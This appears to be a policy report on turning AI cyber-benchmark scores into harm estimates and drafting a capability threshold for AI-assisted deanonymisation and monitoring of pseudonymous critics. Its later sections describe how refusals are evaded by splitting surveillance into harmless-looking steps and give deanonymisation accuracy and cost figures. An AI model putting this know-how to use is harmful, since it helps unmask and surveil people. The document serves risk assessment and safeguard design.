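Nobody has estimated how much harm each increase in surveillance does, but researchers have attempted this for hacking. They want to replace the judgement in tier decisions with a calculation that goes from a benchmark score to a yearly cost.

### Asking experts what a score means

A benchmark score doesn't measure how often a criminal using the model would succeed, so someone has to estimate that rate from the score. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had cybersecurity specialists do this. Expert elicitation means collecting numerical estimates from specialists under fixed rules when nobody has the data to measure something directly. Nuclear regulators in the United States use it to estimate the risks of power plants.

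The scenario was a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets in, installs malware and steals data or money. The pilot study covered only one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had separately estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, and for these five the times ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this were the hardest task its model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to make an estimate alone, discuss it with the other experts in their group and revise it.

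On average, they thought the models of the time would raise the group's chance from 25% to 30–35%, and a model that had mastered Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is now the relevant one, since Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench score at about 93% by July 2026.

The averages come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two of them for misunderstanding it. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups, which disagreed sharply. These are their estimates for the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours:

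| Group | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A (three experts) | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B (two experts) | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. Some of the agreement within each group may therefore depend on who happened to be in it.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have weak technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that CTF tasks are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups accepted the scores but disagreed about what they imply. Murray and colleagues call this the "inference gap" and conclude that building more CTF tasks won't close it.

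Vague questions widened the gap. Experts asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### Nine models of attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation from one step to whole attacks. It built nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account, to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The other models cover extortion with stolen data, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small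 and large electricity networks.

Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 types of objective. They selected the objectives essential to an attack and multiplied the chances of achieving each one.

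Ransomware against companies with yearly revenue of $10–50 million shows how this works. Without AI, the researchers assumed that a gang gets in 60% of the time, then runs its code 50% of the time, gains higher privileges 70% of the time and spreads through the network 65% of the time. Those four steps leave a 14% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65), and five easier ones reduce it to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. Ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, would cause the following yearly damage:

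10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, the researchers worked out that each gang member would take in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible.

To estimate the effect of AI, they linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

| Benchmark | Factors that depend on it |
|---|---|
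| BountyBench | Getting in, running code, gaining privileges, number of attackers, attempts per attacker |
| Cybench | Spreading through the network, encrypting the victim's files, extorting payment, ransom size, recovery cost |

Some of these links are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for example. The researchers linked extortion to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a model could encrypt a victim's files, but they concede that ransom size may depend on neither benchmark.

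For this scenario they ran a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, with the lowest and highest values they found plausible. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

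The experts agreed more about the chance of completing a step than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a model can't supply. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, leaked ransomware.

Running the same study for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total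 risk more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, so the totals from those eight may be too low.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The models leave out any improvement in defence, so the fall doesn't mean that AI helped the defenders. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, without its long tail of very large losses. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but has a small chance of costing $20 million, removing that small chance lowers the average. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

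The estimates are very uncertain. For small-company ransomware with the best AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated experts' outcomes ran from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, a 200-fold range. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets critics identify the particular factor they dispute. The argument about ransomware deposits supports this, because it concerned only the number of attackers, which someone could study without settling anything else.

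### From losses to a threshold

Anterola and colleagues used the same kind of multiplication to compare the thresholds of different developers. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, added up over all types of attack.

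One of their ten types is ransomware against large organisations. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that everyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 60% of attempts. Across all ten types of attack, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

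Only two of the important inputs come from outside evidence: the range result and an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose the number of extra attempts and how to divide the $500 billion among the ten types, adjusting the figures until they added up. They state this openly and call the result an illustration.

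These choices greatly affect the harm estimate. The table shows the ransomware case recalculated under other assumptions, with the cost per success kept at $4 million and the baseline at $100 billion.

| Assumption | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published case: 5,000 extra attempts, 60% succeed | $12 billion |
| Only 8.4% of the extra attempts succeed | $1.7 billion |
| Existing attackers also use the model, and their success rate rises from 50% to 60% | $32 billion |
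| The baseline is 391,000 attempts at 6.4% success, not 50,000 at 50%; attempts still rise by 10% and 60% of the extra ones succeed | $94 billion |

The 8.4% is the paper's alternative estimate, calculated by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. The paper describes the sevenfold gap between it and 60% as an open question. The last row uses the success rate from the small-company scenario. Larger companies may be easier or harder to attack, and the $500 billion total doesn't show whether criminals make a few attempts that often succeed or many that usually fail. Both fit the baseline, but they give very different results once AI is included in the calculation.

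The benchmark also affects the estimate less than the method suggests. If no model had completed the range, the total would still be about $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes that the range doesn't test. AI is likely to help defenders most against these crimes, but the main estimate assumes that it doesn't help them at all. With the harm from common crimes cut by 75% to allow for better defences, the paper's estimate is $30.7 billion.

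The formula is more useful for judging safeguards. If unrestricted public access causes $67.9 billion of extra harm a year and the acceptable limit is $1 billion, safeguards must cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. An auditor could test whether a developer's identity checks and monitoring achieve that. The authors' figures for a version open only to vetted customers range from 0.1% for low-skilled criminals to 9% for state hackers, but they cite no evidence for them.

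### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths and injuries, but stopped before producing a number. For cybercrime, researchers can compare estimates with breach reports, victim surveys and police records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed a modern one succeed from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each factor, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

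Biology also has weaker tests than cybersecurity. It has no equivalent of The Last Ones, which covers a whole attack, still separated models when it was chosen, and has an outside institute to run it. The widely used biology tests mostly measure knowledge, while the hardest stages of making a weapon involve materials and practical skill. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, improving a stage that usually succeeds helps little. A model that raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 90% to 100% raises the chance for the whole operation by only 11% in relative terms.

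*From Attack Benchmarks to Risk Thresholds* describes a threshold that could be used once the evidence exists. Safeguards would begin when pooled expert estimates showed a large enough increase, perhaps a doubling, in the chance of a successful attack, and when the increase came from the hardest stages of the attack. The threshold cannot be applied yet because nobody has collected estimates for those stages using a method that all the developers accept.

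### Surveillance, term by term

The number of surveillance attempts is reasonably easy to define. For stalkers, an attempt is one search for one person, and surveys of victims could give a rough yearly count, as they do for cybercrime. For an office that analyses a city of 5 million every week, the yearly count could be one operation, 5 million people or 260 million weekly judgements. Any of these counts works if harm per success uses the same unit.

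Estimating how much AI changes that number is harder. Anterola and colleagues assume that it adds between 2% and 20% to existing attacks, depending on the type. Surveillance could grow far more abruptly. At the prices worked out earlier, profiling a million people every week would cost about $470 million a year by hand, and perhaps $3.5 million with a cheap enough model. That drop in price might lead a government that does no such profiling to start doing all of it, raising N from zero to 52 million profiles a year. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with attacks that nobody attempts yet. Multiplying a baseline of zero still gives zero, so the estimator has to guess the new number directly.

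The chance of success, P, has better evidence. The 45.1% recall in the LinkedIn test by Lermen and colleagues could serve as P for similar accounts. For monitoring, P could be the share of an office's targets who appear on its list. Experts would still have to judge how far these results apply to people who are hiding, and the malware pilot suggests that the experts might split into groups that disagree.

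The formula also needs an extra term for wrong matches, because it counts only successes. A surveillance version would be

expected harm = N × (P × h + W × w)

where W is the share of attempts that name the wrong person and w is the harm each mistake does. Suppose a wrong match does as much harm as a right one. In the earlier calculation for 100,000 accounts, mistakes would then cause 1% of the harm when every account had a match, and half of it when only one in a hundred did.

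That leaves h, the harm from each success. Hacking victims can report ransoms and repair bills, but there is no agreed unit for the harm from surveillance, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking of cases. The three operations below are invented, and the table assumes that everyone earns $40,000 a year.

| Operation | People watched or exposed | Years of freedom lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
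| An authority unmasks one blogger and jails her for five years | 1 | 5 | $200,000 |
| An employer profiles 50,000 workers and dismisses 20, who each spend a year out of work | 50,000 | 0 | $800,000 |
| An office monitors 5 million residents and arrests nobody, but many stop discussing politics | 5 million | 0 | $0 |

Each column puts a different operation first, and none of them captures the silence in the third.

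Laws that define catastrophe by deaths or dollars don't settle the matter. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53 covers risks of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Monitoring the city would reach $1 billion if it did $200 of damage to each resident, which isn't an absurd estimate for a year of constant observation. But lost privacy isn't property damage in the ordinary sense, and 52 weekly analyses are hard to describe as a single incident. Deaths could also fall outside the definition. If 60 stalkers each used a model to find and kill someone, more than 50 people would die, but not in a single incident.

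The single-incident rule is also a problem for hacking, because most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat $1 billion as a rough yearly reference point, which they can do because hacking harm is already measured in dollars. Doing the same for surveillance would require putting a dollar value on lost anonymity. The biology analysis does not even convert deaths into dollars, although the US government publishes an official value for this, because the conversion would add a number that people could dispute. A dollar value for anonymity would be easier to dispute, and a government that set one might also be conducting the surveillance.

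Surveillance therefore has the opposite problem from biology, which has a clear unit of harm but almost no events to count.

### Doing without the harm term

An assessor can avoid the missing unit by comparing the situation with AI to the situation without it. If the harm from each success stays the same, it cancels out:

(N₁ × P₁ × h) ÷ (N₀ × P₀ × h) = (N₁ × P₁) ÷ (N₀ × P₀)

Murray and colleagues report ratios of this kind for the number of hacking attempts and their chance of success. A ratio for surveillance can be calculated without putting a monetary value on privacy. The agency's 500 analysts can review 10,000 people a day. If a model lets them cover a city of 5 million every week at the same accuracy, they review about 714,000 people a day, or 71 times as many.

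The weak point is the assumption that harm per success stays the same. Being one of 10,000 people under review probably feels different from living in a city where the office reviews everyone. If people stop speaking freely only when they believe everyone is reviewed, the harm per person rises with coverage, and the ratio understates the increase in harm.

Some existing cyber thresholds also have no harm term. Google's level depends on additional expected harm, but OpenAI's capability-based wording describes what a model can do and leaves out the resulting losses. Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold without a harm term. It would require stronger safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones at least once in a fixed number of trials, within a budget of 100 million tokens. They state that this rule would still hold even if their dollar figures were wrong.

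Both rules can leave harm out because someone has already considered it. OpenAI adds a domain to its framework only if the domain could cause severe harm, so its cyber tiers don't have to show this again. Hardly anyone needs convincing that a program able to take over a company's network is dangerous. But recruiters, journalists and people looking for lost relatives all have uses for a model that can profile people from public posts. A surveillance threshold would therefore have to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones by specifying who is using the model, whom they are looking for and whether those people have agreed.

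With that wording, a developer could test for a surveillance tier without ever measuring harm, but could not derive the threshold in the same way as for hacking. A 71-fold increase in the number of people watched is large, but the ratio doesn't show whether safeguards should begin at 71, at 10 or at 2, or how far they should bring the number back down. For hacking, the harm term at least produced a target, the 1.5% of public access. For surveillance, people would have to choose the multiple and argue for it.

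## A draft surveillance threshold, worked through

Suppose a government office wants to name the people behind 100,000 pseudonymous accounts that criticise it. This is close to the best case for the cyber method, because every account has a real owner and every name the office gets is either right or wrong.

The office is invented, but governments do seek such names. In November 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, asked a federal court to stop US officials from unmasking anonymous critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), the ACLU says that government lawyers have issued dozens of grand jury subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) to social media companies, and that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent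 department, sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas in the past year. Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, counts at least 35 grand jury subpoenas and reports the government's reply that ICE investigates credible threats to its staff and is not suppressing speech.

### The assumptions

Nobody has measured any of these figures for a real office. All of them are assumptions.

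| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 |
| Staff | 10 trained analysts, each working 40 hours a week |
| Time allowed | 4 weeks |
| Time to investigate one account by hand | 3 hours |
| Analysts' pay | $30 an hour |
| Working year | 2,000 hours |
| Legal demands to platforms | Enough to name 1,000 owners a year |
| Precision floor | 90% |
| Recall bar | 10% |

### The tier in one sentence

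With those figures, the tier reads as follows:

> A model reaches this tier if it lets a government office with ten trained analysts name, within four weeks, at least 10% of the identifiable owners of 100,000 pseudonymous accounts that contain no names or links. At least 90% of the names must be correct, and the model must work without an analyst guiding each search. The tier applies only if the office could name fewer than 1% of these owners with its own staff, search engines and legal powers.

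An owner is identifiable if the database the office searches contains a record of them. The draft threshold specifies the five elements of a cyber definition (actor, target, automation, scale and baseline) and adds accuracy, which hacking tiers don't need.

The target slot describes people who have taken ordinary care. A stricter version could cover people who plant false details about themselves. Wen and Li tested both precautions on 143 interviews that at least one of their model set-ups had already traced to the right person. After software masked names and places, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the set-ups' average accuracy from 75% to 34%, and no set-up identified the speaker in 44 of the interviews.

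CSIS says an evaluation should also report which steps still need humans and whether the same ability helps defenders. Here, people still have to obtain the posts and the database, and decide what to do with the names. The ability gives defenders some help. Chen and colleagues gave volunteers reports on what an agent had found about them and helped them file deletion requests, which got the original material removed. But this works one person at a time, and only for people who think to check.

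### The stages and their tests

The office's task breaks into stages, and researchers have tested some of them. Ko and colleagues tested matching with InferLink, a benchmark that pairs anonymised records with other material containing one correct match. GPT-5 found the right person in 19 of 20 cases when asked to identify someone. Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 when asked only for ordinary analysis.

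| Stage | Closest existing test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts and a database of candidates | None at this scale | Whether platforms' limits on automated collection would stop the office |
| Extracting clues from posts | Attribute inference tests such as *Beyond Memorization* | Confirmation from the people themselves |
| Matching against a list | The LinkedIn test by Lermen and colleagues; InferLink | Accounts whose owner isn't on the list |
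| Searching the web without a list | AgentDoxx, by Wen and Li | People who have not publicised themselves |
| Declining to name anyone when there is no match | The Reddit test with 5,000 unmatched users | Matches between different platforms |
| The whole operation | None | – |

AgentDoxx also shows that search is the limiting stage when there is no list. Even the best set-up got the right person into the search results for only 53% of the interviews, but once the person appeared there, the models named them 91% of the time. A better search tool could therefore raise the score with no change to the model, so the developer should test the model with the best tools the office could buy.

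### The precision floor and the recall bar

If every owner were identifiable, a model exactly at the recall bar would correctly name 10,000 people. At 90% precision it would give about 11,100 names in all, including about 1,100 names of people who don't own the accounts. Human experts in the study by Chen and colleagues took about 18 minutes to profile one named person. If checking a name took as long, the whole list would take about 3,300 hours, and the analysts have only 1,600. The office would have to act on many names without checking them, and the 90% floor is based on the assumption that it would tolerate one wrong name in ten.

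A higher floor would exclude more models from the tier, though it may sound more careful. The floor should arguably be lower, because an office that mainly wants to frighten its critics might accept far more errors.

The recall bar is based on what the office can already do. At three hours per account, the analysts could investigate 533 accounts in 1,600 hours. Legal demands, at 1,000 a year, would add about 77 names in four weeks. Even if every search succeeded, the total would be about 610 names, or 0.6% of the accounts, so the 10% bar is about 16 times the office's existing ability. A 1% bar would be less than twice that ability, and an error in the three-hour assumption could easily close that gap. With a 50% bar, a developer could clear a model that unmasks 40,000 people.

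### What people and models would cost

Investigating all 100,000 accounts by hand, at three hours each, would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years. The ten analysts would need 15 years, and the work would cost $9 million.

The only published figures for checking the three hours come from a different task. Engadget's *ICE is planning to create a surveillance team that hunts for leads* describes planning documents that gave staff 30 minutes to find leads on the most wanted people and up to eight hours for low-priority cases. These are deadlines, not hours worked, and ICE already knows whom it is looking for. If staff worked the full time allowed on each of the 100,000 accounts, the task would take between 25 and 400 working years.

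The published prices for models come from different tasks too.

| Method | Cost per person | Cost for 100,000 | How the task differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling agent, Chen and colleagues | Under $3 | Under $300,000 | The agent starts with a name and an employer or university |
| Web-search agent, Lermen and colleagues | $1–4 | $100,000–400,000 | The targets had publicly linked their accounts, and researchers then removed the links |
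| Analysts | $90 (assumed) | $9 million (assumed) | – |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the three-hour assumption, because analysts would have to finish each account in eight minutes to match the agent's highest price of $4.

### Can the tier be ruled out?

If all 100,000 owners are identifiable, the LinkedIn results of Lermen and colleagues imply 45,100 correct names and about 456 wrong ones. Recall is then more than four times the bar, and precision is well above the floor. Raising the floor to 99% would not change the result.

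If the number of wrong names stays the same, precision is barely above the floor when a tenth of the owners are identifiable, and below it when only a hundredth are. The office could then keep only the names the model is most confident about, since it needs just 10% recall, but nobody knows how much that would raise precision.

The tier can't be ruled out. The LinkedIn test was easier than the real task because every target was in the database, so a failure could have ruled out the tier, but the attack passed. The attack also used GPT-5.2 and other models from 2025, and stronger models are unlikely to do worse. Under the rule OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a developer would now apply the tier's safeguards without claiming that any model had reached the tier.

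Two kinds of evidence could reverse that decision. The first is a fair test that the best current models fail. Testers could recruit 300 volunteers with records in a database, have professional investigators confirm that each case is solvable, and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the model correctly named 21 or fewer at 90% precision, the developer could be 95% confident that the model's true recall was below 10%.

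The other is evidence that identifiable owners are rare and that models too often name someone for accounts whose owners aren't in the database. Suppose a survey found that only 1% of such accounts had identifiable owners. At 10% recall, the model would get 100 names right among the 100,000 accounts, and the precision floor would allow only 11 wrong ones. In a test with 27,000 unmatched accounts, a model at that limit would make about three false claims, so seven or more would be good evidence that it exceeded the limit. But the share of identifiable owners depends on the database, and a government may have a better one than researchers do.

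Evidence could also move the decision the other way. To show that a model had reached the tier, testers would need to run the whole operation with ten analysts over four weeks, with consenting volunteers hidden among other accounts.

### Watching the same people every week

Now suppose the office already has the names and wants to know each week which of the 100,000 people are becoming a problem. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a similar effort in which ICE pays contractors millions of dollars to watch Facebook, Instagram and X around the clock and flag posts it considers a threat to its agents or its mission.

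It is still easy to write a tier, such as one a model reaches if it lets ten analysts reassess all 100,000 people every week and list those who fit the office's description. Choosing tasks to test for it is harder, because no benchmark tests whether a model can select people from a population, and StreamProfileBench covers only people's changing interests.

The procedure fails to produce a single result at the scoring step, because the score depends on whose labels the tester uses. One plaintiff in the ACLU case, writing about a shooting that involved ICE, posted "Burn ICE to the ground." An official might label that a threat, while the ACLU calls it protected speech. Suppose a model flags 1,000 posts as threats, the office's reviewers agree with 900, and civil liberties lawyers agree with 50. The model's precision is 90% by the reviewers' labels and 5% by the lawyers' labels.

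Using the office's labels would at least measure how well the model serves the office. But a developer testing a model before release doesn't have them, and the office can rewrite its description the following week. There is also no way to derive a precision floor. The 90% floor for names assumed that errors would have consequences for the office, such as visits to the wrong person, but wrongly flagging a critic may have none.

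Comparing the time that analysts and a model would need doesn't require labels, so that comparison still works. Researchers in *Beyond Memorization* needed 13 minutes per profile. At that pace, reading 100,000 profiles a week would take about 540 full-time analysts. ICE's plans called for at least 28 staff, who could cover about 5% of the profiles. With the speedup estimated in the study, a model would need about 90 hours a week. A developer could therefore report that a model had made weekly monitoring practical, but not what score should count as reaching the tier.

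### How the draft could go wrong

The most likely fault is a test population that is unusually visible online. The best set-ups in AgentDoxx named about 48% of people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. When Wen and Li tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. They used a weaker model for the interviews and had no list of correct answers, so the true figure may be higher. But the recall bar is far from both figures and lies between them, so the choice of population could decide whether a system meets it. In a related case, an agent tested by Ko and colleagues named 10 people from 40 old AOL search histories, but the researchers had picked those histories because they kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. Testers can expose this fault by reporting separate scores for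 people who have posted very little.

A threshold can also be so low that old tools already meet it, which testers can check by running an old tool through the same test. In the Netflix experiment by Ko and colleagues, an attacker who knew eight of a person's film ratings could find that person among 1,000 users 98–99% of the time with a method from 2008, and GPT-5 did no better than 99%. Under a test based on that case, a 2008 program would count as dangerous. The older method in the LinkedIn test found only 0.1% of people, so the draft threshold passes this check.

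However, the newer attack without its reasoning step found 26.3% at 90% precision, which is also above the threshold. So withholding only the newest reasoning models would not keep this ability from the office.

Precision may also be lower in a wider population than in the test, as it is when only 1% of account owners are identifiable. Before release, testers can detect this by adding accounts to the test whose owners aren't in the database. After release, someone could check a random sample of 200 names, of which about 20 would be wrong at 90% precision and about 100 at 50%. At 18 minutes a name, the check would take about 60 hours, and the office may have little reason to do it.

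Finally, the safeguards may assume that the user is not the government. Testing each safeguard as if the customer were the actor described in the tier shows where this is a problem.

| Safeguard | Effect on a stalker | Effect on the office |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Removes anonymity and may deter | The office passes, because it is a real public body |
| Reporting misuse to the authorities | May lead to an investigation | The report may go to the office's colleagues |
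| Training the model to refuse | Blocks plain requests | Staff can split the task into harmless-looking steps |
| Limiting how many people a customer can look up | Little, since a stalker needs only one | Slows the work, unless the contract lifts the limit |

Refusals offer little protection even against ordinary users. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block their attack, because each part looks like normal summarising, searching or ranking. Chen and colleagues instructed four models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but this had no effect except on one stage with GPT-4o, where it stopped about 7% of attempts. Safety tests can also miss such requests. Hussain notes that SocialHarmBench, a benchmark that includes surveillance, leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. Most of the office's requests would fall into that category.

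The office could also avoid the developer by using a model that anyone can download and run, because no company can vet or monitor the users of such models. Two of the five best set-ups in AgentDoxx used them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads of their data. Those limits would apply whichever model the office used, though a government might order a platform to hand over the data.

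Courts are another possible check, but only if someone brings a case. A subpoena gives the platform and its users something to challenge, and in the ACLU case, four users have done so. The judge has scheduled a hearing for January 6, 2027. If an office instead runs a model on its own computers to work out names from public posts, no company receives a demand, and the people it names may never find out.
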